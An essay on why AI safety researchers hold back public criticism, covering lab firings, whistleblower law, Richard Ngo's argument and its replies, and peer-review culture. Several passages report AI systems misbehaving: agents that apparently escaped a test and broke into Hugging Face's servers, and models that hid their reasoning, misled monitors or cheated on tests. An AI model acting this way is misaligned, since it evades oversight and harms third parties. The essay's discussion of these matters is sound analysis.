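In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research suggesting that AI might harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was responsible for putting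 the technology into the world. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had hired a chief economist and expanded the scope of its economic research.

Even a moderate preference for publishing good news can mislead readers. Suppose a company runs twenty studies of a safeguard, and ten find that it works while ten find that it fails. If managers approve nine of the favourable papers and five of the unfavourable ones, a reader would conclude that 64% of studies support the safeguard, when only half do. This can happen even if every published paper is accurate and no researcher censors themselves.

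### Shares, jobs and dismissal

OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity doesn't cover unvested equity, which employees normally lose if they leave or are fired. Even if the company threatens no one, an employee with $2 million still to vest who sees a 2% chance of being fired for publishing a critique faces an expected loss of $40,000, not counting salary.

Some people accept the financial loss. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he left two months before his equity was due to vest and said that the money had barely affected his decision. But a few such cases are weak evidence about colleagues who don't give up large sums.

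Three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, and had given no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied leaking its intellectual property.

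OpenAI gave a different account in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its research leaders said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their public letter described. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and that its staff debated safety every day, often very critically. It was also finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

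Outsiders cannot settle this, because OpenAI has not described the breach and, the researchers say, never explained it to them. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. The three researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid contact with outside evaluators altogether.

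Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dispute of the same kind. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

### Loyalty to colleagues

Staff may also keep quiet because they like and respect the people they would criticise. A safety team may have only a few dozen members, who review each other's code and help decide each other's promotions. If a researcher says publicly that a teammate's experiment proves nothing, journalists and rival companies may use the remark against the whole team.

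Belief in the company's purpose makes public criticism harder. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the dangers of AI but had convinced themselves that they must stay in the race, because a less careful company would otherwise win. An employee who accepts this reasoning may expect public criticism of Anthropic's research to help a less careful competitor. Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private while sounding measured in public. NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) points out that nobody can independently verify this claim.

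There is little direct evidence of how much loyalty matters. Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI in 2024, remarked on researchers who did not criticise the company while they worked there. But an employee's silence could equally result from a contract, fear of dismissal or agreement with the company.

Current employees sometimes support public critics. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years unless governments regulate it or companies agree to slow down. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance at 70%.

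A similar exchange followed the resignation of David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports on twelve major launches. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had worked on making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, a current OpenAI employee, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct" in a response quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Achiam also vouched for Robinson as productive, collaborative and free of ideology. If Loury is right that audiences judge critics by their apparent loyalty, this endorsement would make people more willing to consider Robinson's argument, though it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

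These employees spoke frankly, but about the industry as a whole. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* lists twelve people who left OpenAI or Anthropic with a public warning. In the statements it quotes, they object to the companies' priorities, culture, secrecy or military work, but none of them identifies a particular study as unsound. Employees can apparently say that AI may kill everyone and keep their jobs, yet they rarely criticise a colleague's faulty experiment in public. This may be because resignation statements are a poor place for technical detail, or because departing researchers don't want to embarrass friends who are staying.

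### What whistleblower law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, is the first American law written for employees who see dangers in advanced AI. Its whistleblower provisions took effect in January 2026 and protect "covered employees", meaning those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

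Employees may also report that a company has broken other parts of the law, including a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This requirement would matter in disputes like OpenAI's, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal.

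The protection has large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency, and that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. Contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill. Covered employees may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so talking to one would not by itself be protected.

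The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, they could warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice the pay they lost. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. In November, The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending.

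Neither measure is meant for a researcher who thinks a safety paper is weak. Suppose a paper reports that a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a colleague notices that all the test requests resembled those used in training. This is a serious flaw, but it isn't a crime, and it may not endanger anyone if the company never relies on the paper. If the company cites the figure in a safety report, the colleague might argue that its statement is misleading. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which would often cover an honest mistake. Even if the colleague's report succeeded, it would go to officials, and California exempts such reports from its public records law, so other researchers might keep trusting the paper.

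Legislators could try to protect opinions about research quality, but courts would then have to decide whether a company had fired someone for sound criticism or for poor judgement. Universities partly avoid this problem by giving senior academics tenure. AI companies have no equivalent, and they have a reasonable interest in choosing which researchers to employ.

### Negative results that companies publish

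Despite these constraints, companies sometimes publish unflattering results about their own methods. Google DeepMind did so in March 2025 with sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that researchers use to interpret a larger one. A sparse autoencoder breaks the larger model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match an idea people could understand, such as deception. Google DeepMind had invested heavily in the method and released a large public collection of these tools.

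Its researchers tested whether the features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the model's internal activity directly. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of requests not seen in training. Classifiers using the sparse autoencoders did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give the method lower priority but did not call it useless.

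Nanda, who had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, led this team. In December 2025, the team announced a broader change of direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that the team would stop trying to understand models completely and work on problems where it could measure progress on current models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* later described the failure to beat simpler methods as a general pattern in the field, so other researchers evidently took note of the negative results.

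The team was assessing its own work, so it could choose its wording and did not have to accuse anyone else of a mistake. Google also doesn't sell sparse autoencoders. The case is therefore good evidence that the company's review process lets some negative results through, but weaker evidence that an employee could publish the same verdict on another team's project.

Anthropic has published something that bears more directly on its commercial interests. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Customers and regulators might reasonably worry about this, since the company depends on such training to make its product safe. The statement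 also supports the case for the work of Lindsey's team, which looks inside models for problems that training has failed to fix. A team may find it easier to publish bad news that helps justify funding its research.

### When doubts reach the press

Employees who can't or won't publish their doubts sometimes take them to journalists. In August 2026, an unnamed source told Axios that there was "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). A much longer Axios article on 24 November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

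International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts an Axios report that cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal discussions. The sources described models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. They also worried about reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests and may teach them to cheat on those tests. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

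Two dozen sources are enough to show that the concern was not limited to one person. But the two companies employ thousands of people, and nobody knows how many share it. The sources also gave readers conclusions without the experiments behind them, so researchers elsewhere could not check how often the models misled their monitors, or whether a company's published safety tests had missed the problem.

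Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. California's law protects some of them if they report to a "federal authority", but it doesn't define the term, and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. Grassley's bill would protect them if they spoke to Casar.

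## What does unspoken criticism cost AI safety research?

When nobody publicly criticises a weak safety study, the people who kept quiet are seldom the ones harmed. Other researchers may spend months building on the study. Funders may support the wrong group, and job applicants may join it. The public and regulators may believe a system is safe when people who work on it have doubts.

### What would count as evidence

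Wasted research is hard to trace to anyone's silence. Suppose 40 researchers each spend three months, or ten years in total, on a method that an experienced colleague privately considers hopeless. If a public critique would have persuaded a quarter of them to do something useful instead, the colleague's silence wasted two and a half of those years. If they would all have ignored it, all ten years would have been wasted anyway. Chen and colleagues found no sign that critical letters changed how often scientists cited a paper, so researchers may often ignore such critiques.

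Proof would therefore have to show that somebody held the objection at the time, did not publish it, and could have changed other people's plans by publishing it. Most evidence covers only part of this. For example, in a comment on *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo's LessWrong post about the history of AI safety research, a co-author of the study *Safetywashing* wrote that about half the safety benchmarks they had tested were highly correlated with models' general abilities. A better score on such a benchmark may show only that a model is more capable. Researchers who relied on these benchmarks may have misread their results, but the finding doesn't show that anyone had spotted the problem earlier and kept quiet.

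Another commenter thought many junior researchers had wasted their time on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their developers, because they had copied a leading group without understanding its reasons. The commenter suggested that these researchers needed to spend several weeks reading first but feared that mentors and grant-makers would disapprove. The commenter thought this fear was probably exaggerated. If so, asking mentors and grant-makers about it might have prevented as much wasted work as voicing criticism would.

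To show that a lack of public criticism led funders or recruits to misjudge a group, someone would need to compare insiders' private opinions of the group with the grants and job applications it received. They would also need to know whether hearing those opinions would have changed anyone's decision. For example, a funder who had already heard the same doubts privately and made the grant anyway was not misled by the lack of public criticism.

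Evidence about misleading safety claims is more direct, because former staff can describe what a company told them to say. A commenter on *What just happened?* had worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018. According to the commenter, DeepMind guided researchers to tell outsiders who asked about existential risk that such alarmism came from science fiction and that its AI would be safe by design. It took months of internal campaigning to change this. The commenter blamed middle layers of the organisation, not its leaders, and still felt too cautious to say much about DeepMind's distrust of other laboratories. This is one person's recollection, and guidance from an employer is not self-censorship in the narrow sense. But by this account, the company gave the public more reassurance than some of its own researchers would have given.

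Known cases are also a biased sample, because they come from people who eventually spoke. Researchers could get around this by recording their doubts privately and publishing only a hash, a short code computed from a text. If they later released the text, anyone could check that it matched the code and so had existed when the code was published. A commenter suggested this method for ideas that researchers withhold because the ideas would make AI more powerful. Used for criticism, it would show how often people had noticed a flaw before it became public, but not whether speaking up would have helped.

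### Ngo's argument

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up the AI progress that many of them feared. He thinks their reluctance to criticise powerful people in public is one reason nobody stopped this.

According to the argument, many researchers came to justify a project by whether it would advance alignment more than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. That judgement depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. So many scenarios are plausible that a person who wants an exciting job at an AI company can usually find one in which taking the job makes the world safer.

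Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument. If computer chips pile up before anyone knows how to use them well, a later discovery could suddenly make AI dangerously powerful, so it might be safer to make steady progress now. According to Ngo, people used similar reasoning to defend speeding up investment, algorithms and public awareness of AI. Each time, they assumed that something else would keep progress slow, but safety researchers ended up finding reasons to accelerate every input, which left nothing to slow it down.

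Ngo's next premise is that members of the community were extremely afraid of criticising powerful people publicly and were expected to assume that others were reasoning honestly. Individuals might suspect that a colleague was rationalising or lying, but these suspicions never became common knowledge, so people could keep using weak arguments without losing anyone's trust.

Ngo says the distinction between alignment and capabilities then lost most of its meaning. He points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Alignment researchers developed it at OpenAI, where it helped produce ChatGPT. Alignment researchers at DeepMind used it to build Sparrow, a chatbot that Ngo considers important for the company's later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described making a general-purpose assistant as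 a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic's researchers were inventing an assistant so that they could align it, rather than making an existing one safer.

Ngo concludes that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a process he calls "pessimization", cannot be trusted with great power. He thinks the same of communities that fail to hold such people accountable. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

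The history in this argument is better supported than the claim that fear and charity allowed it to happen, which relies mostly on Ngo's memory and the absence of public objections. His most useful example is Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI. Ngo understands that Christiano privately opposed the push to build larger language models, but could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his time there. Observers who didn't know about his objection wrongly took his reputation as evidence that the company's strategy was sound. But Ngo doesn't identify anyone who would have turned down a job or a grant if Christiano had spoken publicly. He also accepts that employees rarely criticise their employers in public, and says he did no better himself.

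### How early critics of OpenAI fared

People did criticise OpenAI in its early years. Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) the month the company launched. He accepted that OpenAI's plan to share its technology made most sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, then asked what would happen if AI suddenly became superhuman.

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman argued that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superhuman AI, a second strong competitor would push DeepMind to hurry and take less care. If it was not relevant, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from groups working on the real problem. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant to date, to OpenAI, in return for a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was $30 million, according to a comment on Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022).

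Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk. They often made the best case they could for it, but he found nobody willing to say they personally thought OpenAI, as its founders had conceived it, was a good idea. If that was typical, the doubts were widespread and the field's most generous funder was acting against them. A commenter thanked Hoffman for saying what they assumed many people privately thought, and suggested that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was too high-status for people to feel comfortable telling him he was wrong.

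The discussion soon drifted from Hoffman's argument, though no one shouted him down. Long stretches of the thread concern whether AI researchers regarded safety advocates as cranks, and whether one anonymous programmer had really received death threats.

In August 2020, Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the risks from AI. Ngo cites the replies as a sign of how deeply people resisted criticising the company. When he reread the post in 2026, he found that he had given it a strong downvote, which lowers a post's score by more than an ordinary vote. In *What just happened?*, he attributes this to a fear that the safety community would alienate OpenAI, and says he was horrified to see how sycophantic he had been. He reconstructed this motive years after the vote, but few people volunteer such embarrassing evidence about themselves, and Shimi could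 not have identified this kind of pressure from the score alone.

But the replies don't fit Ngo's description very well. *Have you read the most upvoted responses to your link?*, a comment from a later dispute over whether LessWrong had been too soft on OpenAI, quotes Ben Pace's answer to Shimi. Pace thought the company would do more harm than good, for the obvious reason that it seemed to be trying to build human-level AI as fast as possible. The commenter argued that strict standards of evidence make a community's criticism better without making it gentler. Another person who answered Shimi saw a different obstacle, which was that it would be easy to name three OpenAI researchers who were reducing the risk but very hard to name three who were increasing it.

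Readers could find serious objections to OpenAI as an organisation, and some were popular. But criticism of particular people, or any change in how the community treated them, seems to have been scarce. *Agrippa's Shortform* describes the resulting confusion from inside effective altruism. By the movement's own beliefs, ordinary work for OpenAI or a competitor seemed to Agrippa to be about the worst thing a person could do, yet Agrippa kept meeting people who did it and wondered whether community norms required everyone to treat this as normal.

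### Objections to Ngo

Replying to *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that alignment work had made AI more commercially valuable. Marks said this was almost inevitable, because many of a product's most visible faults are alignment faults, and thought Ngo had skipped the most important question, which was whether the harm outweighed the benefits. Marks saw real benefits in that today's models mostly refrain from the damage they could do, and reason in ordinary language that people can monitor.

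Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate such comparisons, so he looks instead at whether people's reasoning is easy to corrupt. Another commenter objected that the researchers Ngo criticises had never denied that speeding up AI was bad in itself. They had claimed that other effects outweighed this harm, so showing that they reasoned badly by their own standards requires some estimate of both the harm and those effects.

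Another objection is that people can honestly disagree. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will worry less about making them more capable now. Someone who cares mainly about how good the future is if humanity survives may also accept more risk. These views may be wrong, but people can hold them without self-deception or fear. Ngo's case would be stronger if he could show that people changed their arguments whenever their interests changed. He does find it suspicious that Christiano's retrospective on human feedback did not discuss experimental results, published shortly before ChatGPT appeared, that seemed to show how much the method had improved OpenAI's models.

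Silence can also be a deliberate policy. Marks avoids publicly denouncing or promoting groups so that readers can take technical statements at face value rather than as moves in a power struggle. Marks was happy with this policy but open to revising it. An outsider who didn't know about it might attribute the silence to loyalty to Anthropic.

Some OpenAI staff objected at the time. One commenter had worked on the company's reinforcement learning team when colleagues were building WebGPT, a browsing model that preceded ChatGPT. Supporters said that models able to look things up would be more honest, but the commenter remembered telling everyone involved that this was obviously a poor justification. Fear had not prevented criticism inside the company, but the project went ahead anyway. Public criticism might have warned potential recruits, or it might equally have had no effect.

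Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, argued that rewards matter more than courage. In early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning, but published nothing about them. Over the next few years, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit pointed out that nobody gets credit for a harmful thing they didn't do. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity, attracted attention as a critic partly because he had first worked at OpenAI. If he had been more far-sighted and refused to join, he might have remained unknown.

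### The norms Ngo proposes

Ngo wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about past decisions, rather than a tribunal. He also wants them to consider people's willingness to have these conversations when choosing whom to work for, fund or associate with.

Ngo proposes that researchers act as though they were also choosing for many other people. A researcher who joins a reckless company to make it slightly safer should consider what would happen if everyone with similar views did the same. He also asks people to state publicly which beliefs their major decisions depend on, and to admit when those beliefs prove false or change. For example, a researcher might say they are joining a company because they expect its leaders to delay dangerous models. If the company then releases such a model, others can ask why the researcher is still there. Ngo prefers statements from individuals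 because no particular person has to answer for a group's statement.

Ngo thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly stated an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when the company began advancing them. Ngo complained that no employee had publicly resigned over that change. Jacob Coxon resigned soon afterwards.

Ngo thinks that integrity sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. In his view, criticising powerful people when few others will is much better evidence of integrity than giving to charity or being vegan.

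Stating one's reasons in advance is the most practical of these ideas, because it takes little effort and lets outsiders check a person's record without guessing at motives. In the comments, Ngo suggested a harsher rule under which people would, by default, treat arguments that rely on hard-to-judge alternatives as rationalisation, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. One commenter objected that this would demand too much conformity and exclude strategies that might work, and preferred a community in which people try to reason about such alternatives and sometimes fool themselves. The rule could also discourage criticism, because objections to a research programme often depend on what researchers could have achieved by doing something else.

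### What public criticism achieved

The discussion of Ngo's post is a recent example of criticism that named its target and was corrected within days or weeks. Ngo had accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even an influential 2020 paper on how language models improve with size. Commenters replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo retracted the claim. If he had made it only in private, Amodei's defenders might never have had the chance to answer.

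Another reader gave evidence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, had praised one of OpenAI's papers on human feedback at the time. Ngo said this was surprising and moved him somewhat towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

The post also prompted Marks to give career advice. Marks wrote that for people trying to improve the world, helping their preferred AI company move faster was very unlikely to be the best option. Marks recommended outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, as well as safety teams at AI companies, and thought it plausible that some members of those teams should leave for the outside groups. This advice is valuable to job applicants because it comes from a team leader at Anthropic, and they might not otherwise have heard it. The exchange doesn't show that anybody changed jobs or abandoned a project, and Marks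 continued to disagree with much of the argument.

In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They warned that this research risked repeating the mistakes of scientists who had tried to teach language to apes about 50 years earlier. According to a passage quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a small, overlapping set of authors from a close community had written most of the scheming papers. Their sincere worry about AI might lead them to read too much into behaviour that looked rogue.

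This is a reason to check the scheming studies carefully, but it is not evidence that any particular result is wrong. If researchers mistake an odd response for scheming, they may waste effort on the wrong danger, and sceptics may dismiss the next warning even if it is sound. According to a Vox report that Transformer quotes, the critics wanted more rigour because they took the risks seriously. On Loury's account of reputation, this should have helped them get a hearing, because it made them hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders. Press coverage alone does not show that researchers ran better experiments afterwards.

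### Does good work win anyway?

Most papers in any field are soon forgotten, which is an obvious answer to Larks's worry that weak papers mislead readers and use up money. Researchers who ignore weak papers can spend the time on something better. Google DeepMind's team, for instance, gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of its own test results, and didn't need anyone to denounce them first. Critics had been complaining too. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the wider field of mechanistic interpretability "misguided". But the team's own results were a better reason to change course than Hendrycks's opinion.

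This works when someone can compare two methods on the same task. Marks similarly argued for practical applications because they help separate real insights from illusory ones. But no such test exists for the claim that a whole line of work makes the world safer, and people can believe it for years. Good arguments about strategy may also go unnoticed. Ngo regards Hoffman as more or less the far-sighted critic the field needed, and conceded that the wider community had paid him little attention. Hoffman published his argument, so self-censorship cannot explain why it failed to spread.

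Another weakness of waiting for good work to displace bad work is the delay. A wrong theory about an ancient language can survive for thirty years without hurting anyone, but a company may rely on a faulty safety test within months. The public will learn little from a correction that arrives after the model has caused harm.

### Insularity and the expense of checking

Fear may explain less of the unspoken criticism than the way AI safety researchers work. According to Transformer, the field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues often live with, date and befriend each other. Many of them skip peer review, partly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

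In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual academic venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. Fear was not among these reasons, but researchers who submit nothing to outside reviewers still miss objections that a stranger would have raised freely. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods, though this wasted effort could occur even if nobody in the field were afraid to criticise.

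Reviewing dense technical papers is also difficult, unpaid work, and a critic without access to a company's model may have doubts but too little evidence to publish them.

Insularity and fear partly overlap as explanations, because it is harder to criticise a flatmate than a stranger. A shared funder does not always prevent criticism, however. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, published a long complaint about the narrow group of donors and researchers to which Coefficient Giving belongs.

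The kind of criticism that is missing is a clue to why it is missing. If effort were the whole explanation, only criticism that takes a lot of work would be rare. Judging whether an experiment on a company's private model really shows scheming can take months and special access, so a lack of published objections to it is weak evidence of fear. But it takes only an afternoon to judge whether a browsing tool is a sensible way to make AI honest. OpenAI's staff argued about this among themselves, and the effort of checking is unlikely to be one of their reasons for not doing so in public.

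## When is it right to hold criticism back?

Some researchers keep a criticism to themselves because they think publishing it would do more harm than good, not because they are afraid. They think it might drive someone out of the field, waste people's time, help the field's opponents or make a forum unpleasant to use.

### Harm to junior and under-represented researchers

Harsh criticism may do the most damage to people who already doubt that they belong. For *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*, Silbiger and Stubler (2019) surveyed 1,106 people in science and engineering from 46 countries. They counted a review comment as unprofessional if it was cruel, attacked the author instead of the work, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence or offered nothing constructive. Of the respondents, 58% had received at least one unprofessional review.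 White men were about as likely to have received one as anyone else.

However, the reported effects differed by race and gender. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much these reviews had made them doubt their scientific ability. The estimated chance of answering "not at all" was 40% for white men, 30% for men of colour, 23% for women of colour and 20% for white women. The groups of women included a few non-binary people. Women of colour were the most likely to say that the reviews had greatly delayed their careers.

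The respondents reported their own impressions, so the figures don't show that the reviews caused the delays. Silbiger and Stubler recruited partly through social media and organisations concerned with diversity, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. Even if the figures are accurate, they are not evidence against criticism as such, because the definition was meant to exclude harsh but constructive reviews.

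For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (Dupas, Modestino and colleagues, 2022), 77 observers, mainly graduate students, recorded every exchange in 460 economics talks at 32 universities. Women received 3.8 more questions per talk than men, or 12% more. The gap fell to 2.4 questions after controlling for factors including topic, seminar series and the speaker's university. Women also received about 0.5 more questions per talk that observers rated as patronising, disruptive, demeaning or hostile, and most of these came from men.

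The observers knew each speaker's gender, and many had volunteered because they cared about equal treatment, but male and female observers recorded similar gaps in the number of questions. In *Gender Differences in Economics Seminars* (2026), Dupas, Handlan and colleagues extended the research to thousands of talks, partly by using software to analyse audio, and again found that audiences interrupted women more. But the European University Institute's *Seminar dynamics, perceptions and gender at the EUI Economics Department* (2026) describes 72 seminars in which men and women received similar treatment. Observers rated 2.4% of questions there as negative, yet 61% of the junior researchers surveyed said they often saw negative questions.

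In the 2022 study, Dupas and colleagues found no evidence that women received more criticism than men. The extra questions women received were mostly suggestions and requests for clarification, and at ordinary seminars, as opposed to job talks, nearly all of them came from other women. Discouraging criticism would therefore do little about the unequal treatment. A rule against talking down to speakers would be more relevant, though it may be hard to enforce. At a large conference, saving questions for the end did not remove the gap between women and men.

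Equal treatment can still do unequal harm if some people find an aggressive culture less welcoming than others do. Dupas and colleagues cite an American Economic Association survey in which 46% of women and 18% of men said they had avoided speaking at a conference or seminar for fear of harassment, discrimination or disrespect. Hostility therefore also reduces criticism, because people who don't speak can't point out mistakes. This fits Hullman's view that inclusion and criticism are compatible.

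### Mistaken criticism and the work of answering it

Much criticism is poor. For *Quantifying professionalism in peer review* (Gerwing, Allen Gerwing and colleagues, 2020), two researchers assessed 1,491 referees' reports from ecology and behavioural medicine. They found unprofessional comments in 12% of the reports, and incomplete, inaccurate or unsupported criticism in 41%. In 27%, the referee made a claim without enough explanation or evidence to assess it, and in 14% the referee attacked a common and well-supported method. The reports came from six early-career researchers and a website where people choose what to upload, so the rates may not be typical. Gerwing and colleagues also did not try to determine whether the unsupported criticisms were correct, and some may have been.

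Answering criticism can take authors a long time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025) that a satisfactory answer to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. At that rate, if ten readers each spend six minutes writing a question, an hour in total, the author needs five hours to answer them.

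Zack Davis, a frequent LessWrong author, replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) that this ratio is irrelevant. Checking an argument is usually easier than producing one, and readers can vote down pointless questions. An answer can also help many people besides the person who asked. If those five hours of answers save 200 readers three minutes each, the readers gain ten hours. But Davis acknowledged that his argument depends on readers being able to recognise a bad question. In a specialised field, many can't.

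Answering criticism takes effort, which is a good reason to expect critics to read the paper properly, explain why a flaw matters and cite any work they say is missing. It is a weaker reason to keep criticism private, because other people can answer public criticism for the person criticised, as commenters on Ngo's post did for Dario Amodei.

### Opponents and allies

Members of a small field may worry that outsiders will use their criticism against the whole field. Suppose ten AI safety groups support a proposed law, and one of them publishes a critique of another's evidence. Opponents of the law may quote the critique as though it discredited all ten, and the two groups may stop working together. The damage could be worst when the critique is inconclusive, because the other groups then feel pressed to take sides without knowing who is right. Karnofsky held back partly for a similar reason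 after the FTX collapse.

This could justify waiting a few days to check a claim, or stating clearly which evidence is still sound, but not permanent silence. Habryka described professional communities as networks of people who agree, usually without saying so, to protect each other's reputations. Everyone in the network benefits, but the people who use those reputations to decide whom to trust are scattered and have no part in the agreement. His example was a group of doctors who refuse to join a trial comparing their results because it would hurt their unity. Legislators who rely on the ten groups are in much the same position as the doctors' patients. Opponents also have good reason to look for the flaw, and if they find it, they can accuse the whole coalition of hiding it.

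### LessWrong's ban on Said Achmiz

In August 2025, Habryka banned Said Achmiz from LessWrong for three years. Achmiz was known for asking authors to define a term or give an example, and for persisting if the answer didn't satisfy him. Habryka had spent around 100 hours almost every year for about seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented. Habryka called the decision sad, partly because Achmiz had built GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site, and had helped keep LessWrong's founding essays available.

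Habryka feared two opposite kinds of decline, one where members only praise each other, as people do on LinkedIn, and one where they only sneer. He thought Achmiz protected LessWrong from the first but pushed it towards the second. By his account, Achmiz would ask an innocent-looking question that implied the author had been careless. The author would write a long answer, which Achmiz would dismiss. If anyone objected to the implied judgement, Achmiz would say he was discussing only the content. Authors came away thinking that many people on LessWrong hated them, and some probably never posted again.

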